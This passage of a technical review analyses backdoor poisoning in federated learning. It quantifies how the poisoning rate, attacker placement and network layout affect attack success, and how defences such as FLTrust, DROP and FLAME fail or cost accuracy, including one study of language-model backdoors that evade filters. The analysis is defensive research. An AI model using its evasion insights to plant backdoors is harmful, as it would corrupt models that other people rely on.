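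With 1% of clients malicious, making the data more uneven raised the average ASR by only 3.4 points. The ASR was 79.89% at $\alpha = 100$, where the data is nearly IID, 80.00% at $\alpha = 1$, and 83.33% at $\alpha = 0.01$, where each client has mostly one class. Under MetaFed, which gives each client its own model, the ASR fell slightly as the data became more uneven.

The argument also applies only to coordinated updates. Lai and colleagues found that when malicious clients simply trained on poisoned data, their updates scattered about as much as clean ones, which weakened the attack. In their tests on tweets, results for ordinary data poisoning changed only modestly across the range of $\alpha$. The CollaPois and CACTUS results are therefore compatible. CollaPois uses a backdoored model prepared in advance, which does not depend on each malicious client's class mix, whereas the CACTUS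 attack has to learn from local data during training.

### Differences between clients

Lai and colleagues also object to reporting only an average ASR, because it can hide a group of clients on which the backdoor works very well. With 0.5% of clients malicious, they report an ASR above 70% for 15% of the clean clients.

In a test on FEMNIST with a defence, clean clients were ranked by the sum of their accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). The top 1% had an ASR of 98.49%, the rest of the top quarter 67.11%, the next quarter 58.21% and the bottom half 31.60%. The average over all clients, about 47%, describes few of them well.

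Ranking clients by their results exaggerates such differences, since some reach the top by luck. Each client had only about 36 test images on average. But luck is unlikely to produce a gap of 67 points, and ASR also tended to be higher for clients whose class mix, measured separately, was more like the attackers' pooled data.

An average MTA can likewise hide a client that has lost all accuracy on its main class.

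### Averaging with neighbours

In decentralised federated learning, each client keeps its own model and exchanges it with certain other clients, called its neighbours. Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, use the rule

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \beta\, w_i + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} w_j$$

when neighbours are combined by plain averaging. Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of client $i$'s neighbours, $d_i$ is their number, and all the models have just finished a round of local training. The mixing ratio $\beta$ is the weight a client gives to its own model.

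If $p_i$ of a clean client's neighbours are poisoned, their models get a total weight of

$$(1-\beta)\,\frac{p_i}{d_i}$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, one poisoned neighbour out of ten gets 5% of the weight. On a ring, where each client has two neighbours, a poisoned one gets 25%. A clean client with no poisoned neighbours receives no poison in the first round, whatever the share $m$ of poisoned clients in the whole network.

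Poison then spreads one link per round and weakens with each link. On the same ring, an update has a weight of 25% when it first reaches the next client, 6.25% two links away and 1.6% three links away. More of the update arrives in later rounds by longer routes, so distance matters most when training is short or when clean training quickly erases the backdoor.

Raising $\beta$ also creates a trade-off. In tests on traffic signs with defences that filtered little, backdoors became stronger as clients relied more on their neighbours. But relying more on their own models lowered main-task accuracy, because clients learned less from one another.

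A client's influence also depends on its number of links. If every client averages its own model equally with those of all its neighbours, a client's long-run weight is proportional to $d_i + 1$, where $d_i$ is its number of neighbours. Syros, Yar and colleagues studied a 60-client network with an average of 19.2 neighbours per client and a few highly connected hubs. Three malicious clients, 5% of the total, would have an average combined weight of 5% if chosen at random. If each had 40 neighbours, their combined weight would be about 10%.

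This agrees with their finding that networks with hubs were the most vulnerable of the types they compared. However, the attackers also enlarged their updates, so the results do not measure the effect of poisoned data alone. Lost connections strengthened the attack further, as one would expect if missing clean updates give the poisoned ones more weight.

### The CACTUS sweep

Feng and Stiller use $\rho$ for the share of malicious clients, so it corresponds to $m$, not a share of poisoned examples. The pooled share $s$ isn't defined in the usual way for their attack, because the backdoor enters through an extra term in the training loss instead of relabelled recordings. The sweep used IID data and ten fully connected clients, and the scores are again averages over nine rules.

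| Malicious clients | ASR | MTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | not applicable | 96.35% |
| 1 | 1.10% | 96.30% |
| 3 | 51.20% | 96.26% |
| 5 | 81.60% | 96.33% |
| 7 | 98.77% | 95.89% |

MTA fell by at most 0.46 points while the average ASR rose from 1.1% to 98.8%. The average rose smoothly, but FedAvg's ASR rose more steeply. It was at most 9.9% with one malicious client, since the nine success rates add up to that, and 95.39% with three. In the other small federations described earlier, ASR also rose most sharply between one and three or four poisoned clients out of ten.

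Beyond three malicious clients, most of the increase in average backdoor success comes from the more resistant rules failing. The five rules that had already let the backdoor through could add at most another 4.8 points to the average, so the other four must account for the remaining 43 or so.

Adding clients lowered both ASR and MTA, even at a fixed share of 30%. With 20 clients, ASR was 33.7% and MTA was 95.14%; with 50, they were 6.0% and 92.04%. Feng and Stiller suggest that the clients' models drift apart in larger networks, which may impede the spread of the backdoor. Another possible cause is that each client trained less. If the clients divided the same recordings among themselves, each of the 50 had a fifth as much data as in the ten-client network and took a fifth as many steps per round. Their 20 rounds would then equal about four rounds with ten clients, and the backdoor had barely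 appeared by round 5 in the original FedAvg run.

### Network layout and the placement of attackers

With three malicious clients out of ten, the average ASR in CACTUS was 15.2% on a ring, 43.5% on a random network with an average of four neighbours, 55.3% with six, and 51.2% on a fully connected network. MTA was 94.24% on the ring and 96.21% with six neighbours. More links helped both tasks up to a point, since both have to spread through the network.

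Bouchiha and colleagues seem to have found the reverse. Without a defence, the peak ASR was 97.8% on a ring and 65.3% in a network of 50 clients with ten neighbours each. But Feng and Stiller average the ASR over all clean clients, while Bouchiha and colleagues report the highest ASR of any clean client. On a ring, the backdoor strongly affects clean clients beside an attacker and barely reaches distant ones, so the maximum can be high while the average is low. The attacks and tasks also differed, so the metric may not fully explain the disagreement.

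The attackers' positions can change the result even when the network and $m$ stay fixed. Suppose ten of 40 clients on a ring are malicious. If they are evenly spaced, 20 of the 30 clean clients have a poisoned neighbour, and every clean client is within two links of an attacker. If all ten sit side by side, only two clean clients have a poisoned neighbour, the farthest are 15 links away, and eight of the attackers exchange models only with other attackers.

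*DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as expected, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was much lower when the attackers were unevenly placed. In a separate demonstration, one client trained its model to label a picture of a shark as "ship", and the false label had a weaker effect on the models of clients farther away.

Their placement test used the distributed attack of Xie and colleagues, in which each attacker trains on only a piece of the trigger. This may have exaggerated the effect of placement, because a clean client near one group of attackers may receive only some of the pieces. In the same kind of network, with the total number of poisoned pixels held equal, attackers who used the whole trigger had an ASR of 78.2% under one decentralised training method, compared with 65.6% for the distributed attack. Under another method, the figures were 76.4% and 71.2%.

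## How defences change the trade-off

Without a defence, more poison usually raises the ASR and barely lowers the MTA. If the server inspects updates, however, a higher local poisoning rate makes poisoned clients easier to recognise, so the ASR can fall as the amount of poison increases. The defence can also lower the MTA, often by much more than the poison does, even when nobody attacks.

### Why more poison can lower the ASR

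Many defences look for outliers among the updates. Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Clustering defences sort updates into groups and usually discard the smaller group. These methods work only if poisoned updates are far enough from clean ones.

The one-step formula from earlier shows how this distance depends on the local rate $r$. Poison shifts a client's update by $r$ times the difference between the backdoor and main-task steps. Let $D$ be the length of that difference, and suppose updates also scatter randomly around their group's mean, with a mean squared distance of $\sigma^2$. The average squared distances are then

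$$\text{clean to clean: } 2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{clean to poisoned: } 2\sigma^2 + r^2 D^2$$

Doubling $r$ quadruples the extra term, so a filter could go from missing most poisoned clients to catching nearly all of them over a narrow range of rates. The ASR would then rise with the poisoning rate at first and fall once the filter began to catch poisoned clients. Uneven client data increases $\sigma^2$, which makes the poison harder to detect.

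### Nine defences at three poisoning rates

Syros and colleagues compared nine defences on CIFAR-10, using IID data and making a fifth of the clients malicious. Besides Multi-Krum, they tested these methods:

- Median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients.
- FLARE compares how the clients' models represent inputs in their second-to-last layer.
- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble one another.
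- FLAME combines clustering with limits on update length and random noise.
- FLIP has clients reconstruct likely triggers and train against them.
- FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from clean data.
- DROPlet clusters updates and keeps a record of suspicious clients.
- DROP adds a cleaning step, distillation, to DROPlet.

| Defence | MTA, no attack | ASR at 1.25% | ASR at 2.5% | ASR at 5% |
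| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.56% | 85.5% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| FLTrust | 87.68% | 90.4% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| DROPlet | 87.33% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Median | 87.07% | 95.3% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 85.66% | 86.0% | 97.5% | 98.6% |
| FLARE | 85.29% | 92.5% | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| FLAME | 85.12% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| FoolsGold | 83.59% | 83.0% | 92.6% | 94.3% |
| FLIP | 81.25% | 53.4% | 73.4% | 48.8% |
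| DROP | 76.07% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Under FLARE and DROPlet, raising the poisoning rate made the attack fail. With DROPlet, the ASR fell abruptly, as the distance formula would suggest, from 91.3% to 0.1% when the poisoning rate doubled. Under five other defences, the ASR rose with the poisoning rate much as it did without a defence, so these methods apparently did not detect poisoned updates even at the highest rate.

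The poisoning rate at which detection begins also depends on the attack and the task. Against Chameleon, which changes how malicious clients train, the ASR under DROPlet was 99.8%, 99.9% and 0.4% at the same three rates. Multi-Krum failed on CIFAR-10, but on EMNIST the ASR under it fell from 78.75% to 5.0% between the two lower rates. A defence tested at a single rate can therefore appear highly effective or ineffective depending on the rate chosen.

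Some ASRs are higher with a defence than without one. At the lowest poisoning rate, for example, the ASR is 91.3% with DROPlet and 85.5% with no defence. These differences don't show that the defence helped the attacker, because two nominally identical undefended runs differed by 8.4 points.

*BackFed* attributes the failure of the median and similar rules to low poisoning rates, which leave only subtle differences between updates. However, its malicious clients poisoned 31% of every batch, which is not a low rate, so the rate alone evidently does not determine how visible the poison is.

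### What distillation costs

DROP kept the ASR near 1% at all three rates because it does not depend entirely on finding the poisoned clients. After clustering, it trains a fresh copy of the shared model to imitate the average outputs of the client models that passed the filter. The training inputs are synthetic images from a generator, which the server initialises with a small set of clean examples. These images are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy has little opportunity to learn the backdoor.

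The copy is also imperfect on ordinary images. With poisoning rates of 1.25%, 2.5% and 5%, DROP's MTA was 76.05%, 76.53% and 75.18%, compared with 87.32% to 87.55% for the undefended model. Nearly all of this loss came from the defence, as the matched runs described earlier showed.

The loss in MTA depended strongly on the training settings. With DROP, across the ten CIFAR-10 settings described earlier, MTA was 7.5 to 20.4 points lower than without a defence, and ASR was at most 5.5%. MTA fell by 7 to 9 points in the three settings with five or ten local epochs and by 11 to 20 points in the seven with two. Syros and colleagues distilled the CIFAR-10 model only every fifth round so that it could recover in between. More local training per round probably helped it recover.

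DROP's effect on MTA also depended on the task. Without an attack, DROP reduced MTA by 9.3 points on CINIC-10 but caused no measurable loss on EMNIST, where MTA was 89.32% with DROP and 89.01% for the undefended model. DROP also needs more computation than DROPlet, taking two hours for one non-IID run compared with about 30 minutes.

### Trust scores from clean reference data

FLTrust requires the server to hold a small clean dataset, called a root set. In each round, the server trains its own copy of the current model on this set and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client's update $\Delta_k$ a score based on the angle between the two:

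$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k\cdot\Delta_0}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

An update in the same direction as the reference scores 1, and one that is perpendicular or points the other way scores 0. The server also rescales every client update to the length of the reference update, then takes an average weighted by the scores:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_k s_k\,\dfrac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

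A client cannot gain influence by sending a longer update or holding more data. If every score is zero, the server applies its own update.

Perifanis and Pavlidis added FLTrust to their sketch experiment, using a root set of 1,000 sketches, 100 from each class.

| Malicious clients | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, FLTrust | MTA, FedAvg | MTA, FLTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.42% | 0.47% | 97.64% | 97.62% |
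| 1 | 0.73% | 0.62% | 97.64% | 97.62% |
| 3 | 21.87% | 1.76% | 97.34% | 97.52% |
| 5 | 31.27% | 4.02% | 97.10% | 97.46% |
| 10 | 54.71% | 50.20% | 96.84% | 96.48% |

FLTrust did not measurably reduce main-task accuracy (MTA) without an attack, and it raised MTA slightly when three or five clients were malicious. This increase was clearer with label flipping, which directly damages the main task. With three malicious clients, FLTrust reduced the share of circles misread as donuts from 12.60% to 0.80% and raised MTA from 96.48% to 97.64%.

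FLTrust never excluded a client in these runs. In the backdoor test with three malicious clients, honest clients scored 0.419 on average and malicious ones 0.219, so the malicious clients' combined weight fell from 34.3% to 18.2%. With five malicious clients, it fell from 50.1% to 26.6%.

The ASR fell proportionally much more than the weight, which Perifanis and Pavlidis take as a sign that the rescaling also helped. The steepness of the dose-response curve could also explain much of the drop. Each malicious client poisoned 20% of its data, so the new weights correspond to poisoned shares of about 3.6% and 5.3%. Under plain FedAvg, the ASR was 0.73% at a share of 2.0% and 21.87% at 6.8%. The ASRs under FLTrust, 1.76% and 4.02%, fall between those two values.

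When all ten clients were malicious, the scores could only shift weight from one poisoned update to another. Every client still had 80% clean data, so its update broadly agreed with the reference and received a positive score. If all the scores are equal, they cancel out of the formula, leaving only the rescaling.

These tests favoured the defence because the root set came from the same distribution as the test sketches and the malicious clients did not adapt to FLTrust. With five malicious clients, the ASR was still rising slowly, from 3.00% at round 40 to 4.02% at round 50, so FLTrust may have delayed part of the backdoor instead of preventing it.

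### Why FLTrust failed on CIFAR-10

In the tests by Syros and colleagues, FLTrust had almost no effect on the ASR. Uneven client data can't explain this, because their clients had IID data, unlike those in the sketch experiment. A more likely cause is the share of poisoned data at each malicious client, which was 20% in the sketch experiment but at most 5% in their CIFAR-10 tests, all of it in one class.

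A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the backdoor gradient is perpendicular to the main gradient and ten times as long, and that the reference update follows the main gradient exactly. A client that makes one gradient step then has a score of

$$s = \frac{1-r}{\sqrt{(1-r)^2 + (10r)^2}}$$

The score is 0.37 at a local poisoning rate of 20% and 0.99 at 1.25%. FLTrust would therefore greatly reduce the weight of a client that poisons 20% of its data and leave the weight of one that poisons 1.25% almost unchanged.

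The choice of which layers to train also matters. On the sketches, clients trained only the last layer of a network that already recognised them, so the main task required little further change and the backdoor could make up a large part of a malicious update. On CIFAR-10, clients trained all of ResNet-18 from the start of the attack, so their updates contained much main-task learning, which could hide a small backdoor component.

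Even a successful reduction in the malicious clients' weight would have lowered the ASR less for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 than for the frozen network. The frozen network was on the steep part of its curve, where halving the dose greatly lowers the ASR, while ResNet-18's ASR was near its maximum. Without a defence, reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 2.5% lowered ResNet-18's ASR by only 1.8 points, so halving the malicious clients' weight would probably not have stopped the backdoor either. Neither study varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

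### When clean clients lose their majority

Outlier filters rely on most updates being clean. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption in their language-model experiments with Krum and FreqFed, which looks for poisoned updates in the frequency components of the clients' parameters. At a poison ratio of 10%, both defences kept the ASR near zero while fewer than half the clients held poisoned data. They failed when more than half did, because the clean updates were then the outliers. The defences lowered MTA by 1% to 2% on average.

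A third defence, FoundationFL, adds synthetic updates to those from the clients and then applies a robust aggregation rule such as the median. The ASR still rose as more clients held poisoned data, much as it did without a defence.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current defences cannot handle poison spread thinly over many honest clients. Their test supports the claim about many clients, but it is weaker evidence about thinly spread poison because the poisoning ratio stayed at 10%. The CIFAR-10 results at low poisoning rates are better evidence for that. If every client holds the same share of poison, comparing clients cannot reveal it at any poisoning rate, because there is no clean group.

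Filters can fail well before malicious clients reach a majority. When Syros and colleagues raised the malicious share of clients from 20% to 40% on EMNIST, with a poisoning rate of 2.5%, the ASR rose from 1.00% to 99.25% under Multi-Krum and from 2.50% to 89.50% under FLAME. They point out that random selection can give malicious clients a majority in some rounds. With 40 malicious clients among 100 and 50 drawn per round, however, this would happen in only about 1% of rounds, which is unlikely to explain the whole failure. Multi-Krum may also have kept more updates per round than the clean clients submitted.

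DROPlet's record of suspicious clients is meant to help in such rounds. A client gains penalty points when the clustering flags it and loses some when it does not, and the server excludes any client that still has points. At 40% malicious clients, DROPlet held the ASR to 0.75% on EMNIST and 0.8% on CIFAR-10, but the ASR was 99.73% on CINIC-10. If the clustering often flags the wrong group, the wrong clients will accumulate points.

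### Removing the wrong clients

A filter that removes clean clients can make the attack stronger. Let $m$ be the poisoned share of the updates in a round. If the filter removes a share $a$ of the clean updates and a share $b$ of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of what remains is

$$m' = \frac{m(1-b)}{m(1-b) + (1-m)(1-a)}$$

This is larger than $m$ whenever $a$ is larger than $b$.

*BackFed*'s results for FLAME on CIFAR-10 show how this can happen. The data were non-IID, and each round the server drew ten clients from a pool of 100, which included ten malicious ones. In rounds with at least one malicious client, FLAME removed 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. These rounds had 1.5 malicious clients on average. If both percentages are pooled over these rounds, FLAME also removed about 47% of the clean updates, which raised the poisoned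 share of the remaining updates from 15% to 23%. The ASR for the fixed trigger was 84.2% with FLAME, compared with 58.2% under FedAvg.

Defences can also remove benign updates when there is no attack. In *BackFed*'s FEMNIST results, FLAME removed 39.3% of the updates in rounds with no malicious clients. BackdoorIndicator, another detector, removed 99.1%, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% under FedAvg.

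The number of exclusions does not predict the loss of accuracy well. RFLBAT, another filter, removed only 7.7% of the updates, yet the model's accuracy was 70.7%, lower than the 72.6% with FLAME. Which clients a filter removes probably matters more than how many, since excluding the only clients with many examples of some character would harm the model more than excluding several ordinary clients.

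Robust averaging can fail similarly when clients have different data. *BackFed* also trained models on FEMNIST from scratch under each defence with no attack. Accuracy was 68.2% under Krum, 54.1% under the median and 10.2% under FoolsGold. The median lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points when Syros and colleagues tested it on IID data from EMNIST, a similar dataset, but the two studies also used different models and training settings.

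Syros and colleagues varied how evenly the data was distributed, at a poisoning rate of 1.25%. These are their CIFAR-10 results for FLAME and DROP.

| Dirichlet parameter | FLAME MTA | FLAME ASR | DROP MTA | DROP ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.43% | 0.4% | 69.28% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 10.00% | 0.0% | 73.05% | 93.0% |
| 100 | 82.34% | 31.5% | 72.42% | 80.6% |
| IID | 84.86% | 88.7% | 76.05% | 1.3% |

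FLAME's ASR of zero at a parameter of 10 came from a useless model. Its MTA was 10.00%, which is what a model would score on CIFAR-10's ten equally sized classes by giving every picture the same label. If that label isn't the attacker's target, the ASR is zero. In the MNIST collapse described earlier, the label was the target, so the ASR was 100%.

On CIFAR-10, DROP held ASR to about 1% on IID data but lost this protection on the three Dirichlet splits. Its MTA was 14.3 to 17.0 points below the undefended model on those splits, compared with 11.5 points on IID data. Syros and colleagues attribute the results to uneven data and the difficulty of the task, but unevenness is a weak explanation at a Dirichlet parameter of 100, where the clients' class mixtures are almost the same as in the IID split. Dirichlet splits can also give clients different amounts of data, which might have affected the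 clustering.

On EMNIST, filtering weakened more gradually. Multi-Krum's ASR rose from 1.0% with IID data to 2.5%, 16.75% and 80.75% at parameters of 100, 10 and 1. This would be expected if greater scatter among clean updates gradually hid the poisoned ones.

### Clipping and noise

Clipping limits the length of each update to a maximum $C$, and some defences then add random noise:

$$\tilde\Delta_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right) + \text{noise}$$

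Clipping works best against enlarged updates. A client that only poisons its data may send an update of ordinary length, which clipping leaves unchanged. In *BackFed*'s CIFAR-10 tests of such attacks, clipping only lowered the fixed trigger's ASR from 58.2% to 48.9%. In the FEMNIST test without an attack, clipping lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 73.3%.

Noise is meant to disrupt whatever pattern the backdoor relies on, but it also disrupts the main task. Small amounts of noise per parameter add up in a large model, because noise with a standard deviation of $\nu$ on each of $d$ parameters has a total length of about $\nu\sqrt{d}$. With ten million parameters and a standard deviation of 0.0005, that length is about 1.6, nearly a third of the length of an update clipped to 5.

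*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Weak-DP, a defence that combines clipping with noise in the shared model. The name refers to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. Weak-DP uses similar tools but adds too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The paper tested it against model replacement and two other attacks that also tamper with the clients' models.

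| Dataset | Attack | ASR, FedAvg | ASR, Weak-DP | MTA, FedAvg | MTA, Weak-DP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 65.21% | 19.11% | 85.21% | 81.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Constrain-and-scale | 13.88% | 24.64% | 87.37% | 79.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Edge-case PGD | 63.65% | 15.75% | 88.17% | 72.11% |
| EMNIST digits | Model replacement | 95.67% | 9.21% | 99.12% | 98.68% |
| EMNIST digits | Constrain-and-scale | 53.23% | 51.45% | 98.56% | 98.45% |
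| EMNIST digits | Edge-case PGD | 88.37% | 85.02% | 99.11% | 98.65% |

MTA on CIFAR-10 was 3.9 to 16.1 points lower with Weak-DP than with FedAvg, but on the much easier digit task it was less than half a point lower. The loss in MTA had little relation to the reduction in ASR. Weak-DP lowered the ASR substantially in three of the six tests, barely changed it in two, and raised it in one. Hu and colleagues did not report results for Weak-DP without an attack, so part of the loss in MTA may come from the interaction between the noise and the attack.

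In an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that differential-privacy noise reduced accuracy less but did not protect against either of the two attacks tested. MTA was 1.7 and 2.3 points lower than without a defence, and the ASR was still about 98%. In language models, *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) found that clipping with the most noise that still allowed stable training clearly reduced performance and left the ASR at 100%. That attack came from a malicious server, so the result is better evidence of how noise affects performance than of how well it protects against poisoned clients.

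None of these tests varied the poisoning rate. The closest evidence is for FLAME, which uses clipping and noise alongside its filter. In the IID comparison by Syros and colleagues, FLAME's MTA was 2.4 points below the undefended model with no attack, and 2.7, 2.3 and 2.4 points below it at poisoning rates of 1.25%, 2.5% and 5%, so the gap barely changed. With different training settings, the gap was 5.8 points even without an attack. The task and training settings therefore seem to affect the loss of accuracy much more than the poisoning rate does, although these results can't separate the effect of noise from that of excluding clients.

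### Comparing defences by both scores

A fair comparison needs four runs: with and without the defence, each with and without poison. The total loss of accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{MTA}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{none}} - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{def}}}_{\text{cost of the defence}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{MTA}_{\text{clean}}^{\text{def}} - \mathrm{MTA}_{\text{poisoned}}^{\text{def}}}_{\text{cost of the poison under the defence}}$$

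For DROP on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the two parts are 11.49 and 0.89 points. The operator loses the first part even in the many systems that nobody attacks. Comparison with the fourth run, which has poison but no defence, shows how much the defence reduced the ASR.

A low ASR is useful only if the model still performs its main task. RLR, a defence that reverses the server's step for parameters on which clients disagree, lowered the ASR for *BackFed*'s fixed trigger from 65.2% to 0.2% on FEMNIST. But a model trained from scratch on FEMNIST under RLR had an accuracy of only 27.9% without any attack. It is therefore useful to measure how often the model gives triggered inputs their true label, because a model that gives every input the same label would score poorly even if its ASR were zero.

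MTA can also be misleading. FLIP rejects inputs when the model has low confidence, and Syros and colleagues warn that omitting the clean inputs it wrongly rejects inflates its MTA. Counting those rejections as errors would make its MTA comparable with that of other defences.

One defence is clearly better than another if it has a lower ASR and a higher MTA under the same conditions. At a poisoning rate of 2.5% on CIFAR-10, DROPlet does better than DROP on both measures. At 1.25%, DROPlet's MTA is 11.4 points higher than DROP's, but it gives no protection. An operator does not know the rate in advance, so the highest ASR over a range of rates is more informative than the ASR at a single rate. Over the three rates, the highest ASR was 1.3% for DROP, 73.4% for FLIP and above 90% for every other defence.

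Choosing between DROP and DROPlet at the lowest rate requires a judgement about harm. Suppose a successful attack does $h$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, and a small share $p$ of inputs are triggered planes. DROP avoids successful attacks on 90.0% of those planes but makes 11.44 more errors per 100 ordinary inputs. It does less harm overall if

$$p\,h > \frac{11.44}{90.0} \approx 0.127$$

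If one successful attack is as bad as 100 ordinary errors, DROP is worth using only when more than about 0.13% of inputs (one in 790) are triggered planes.
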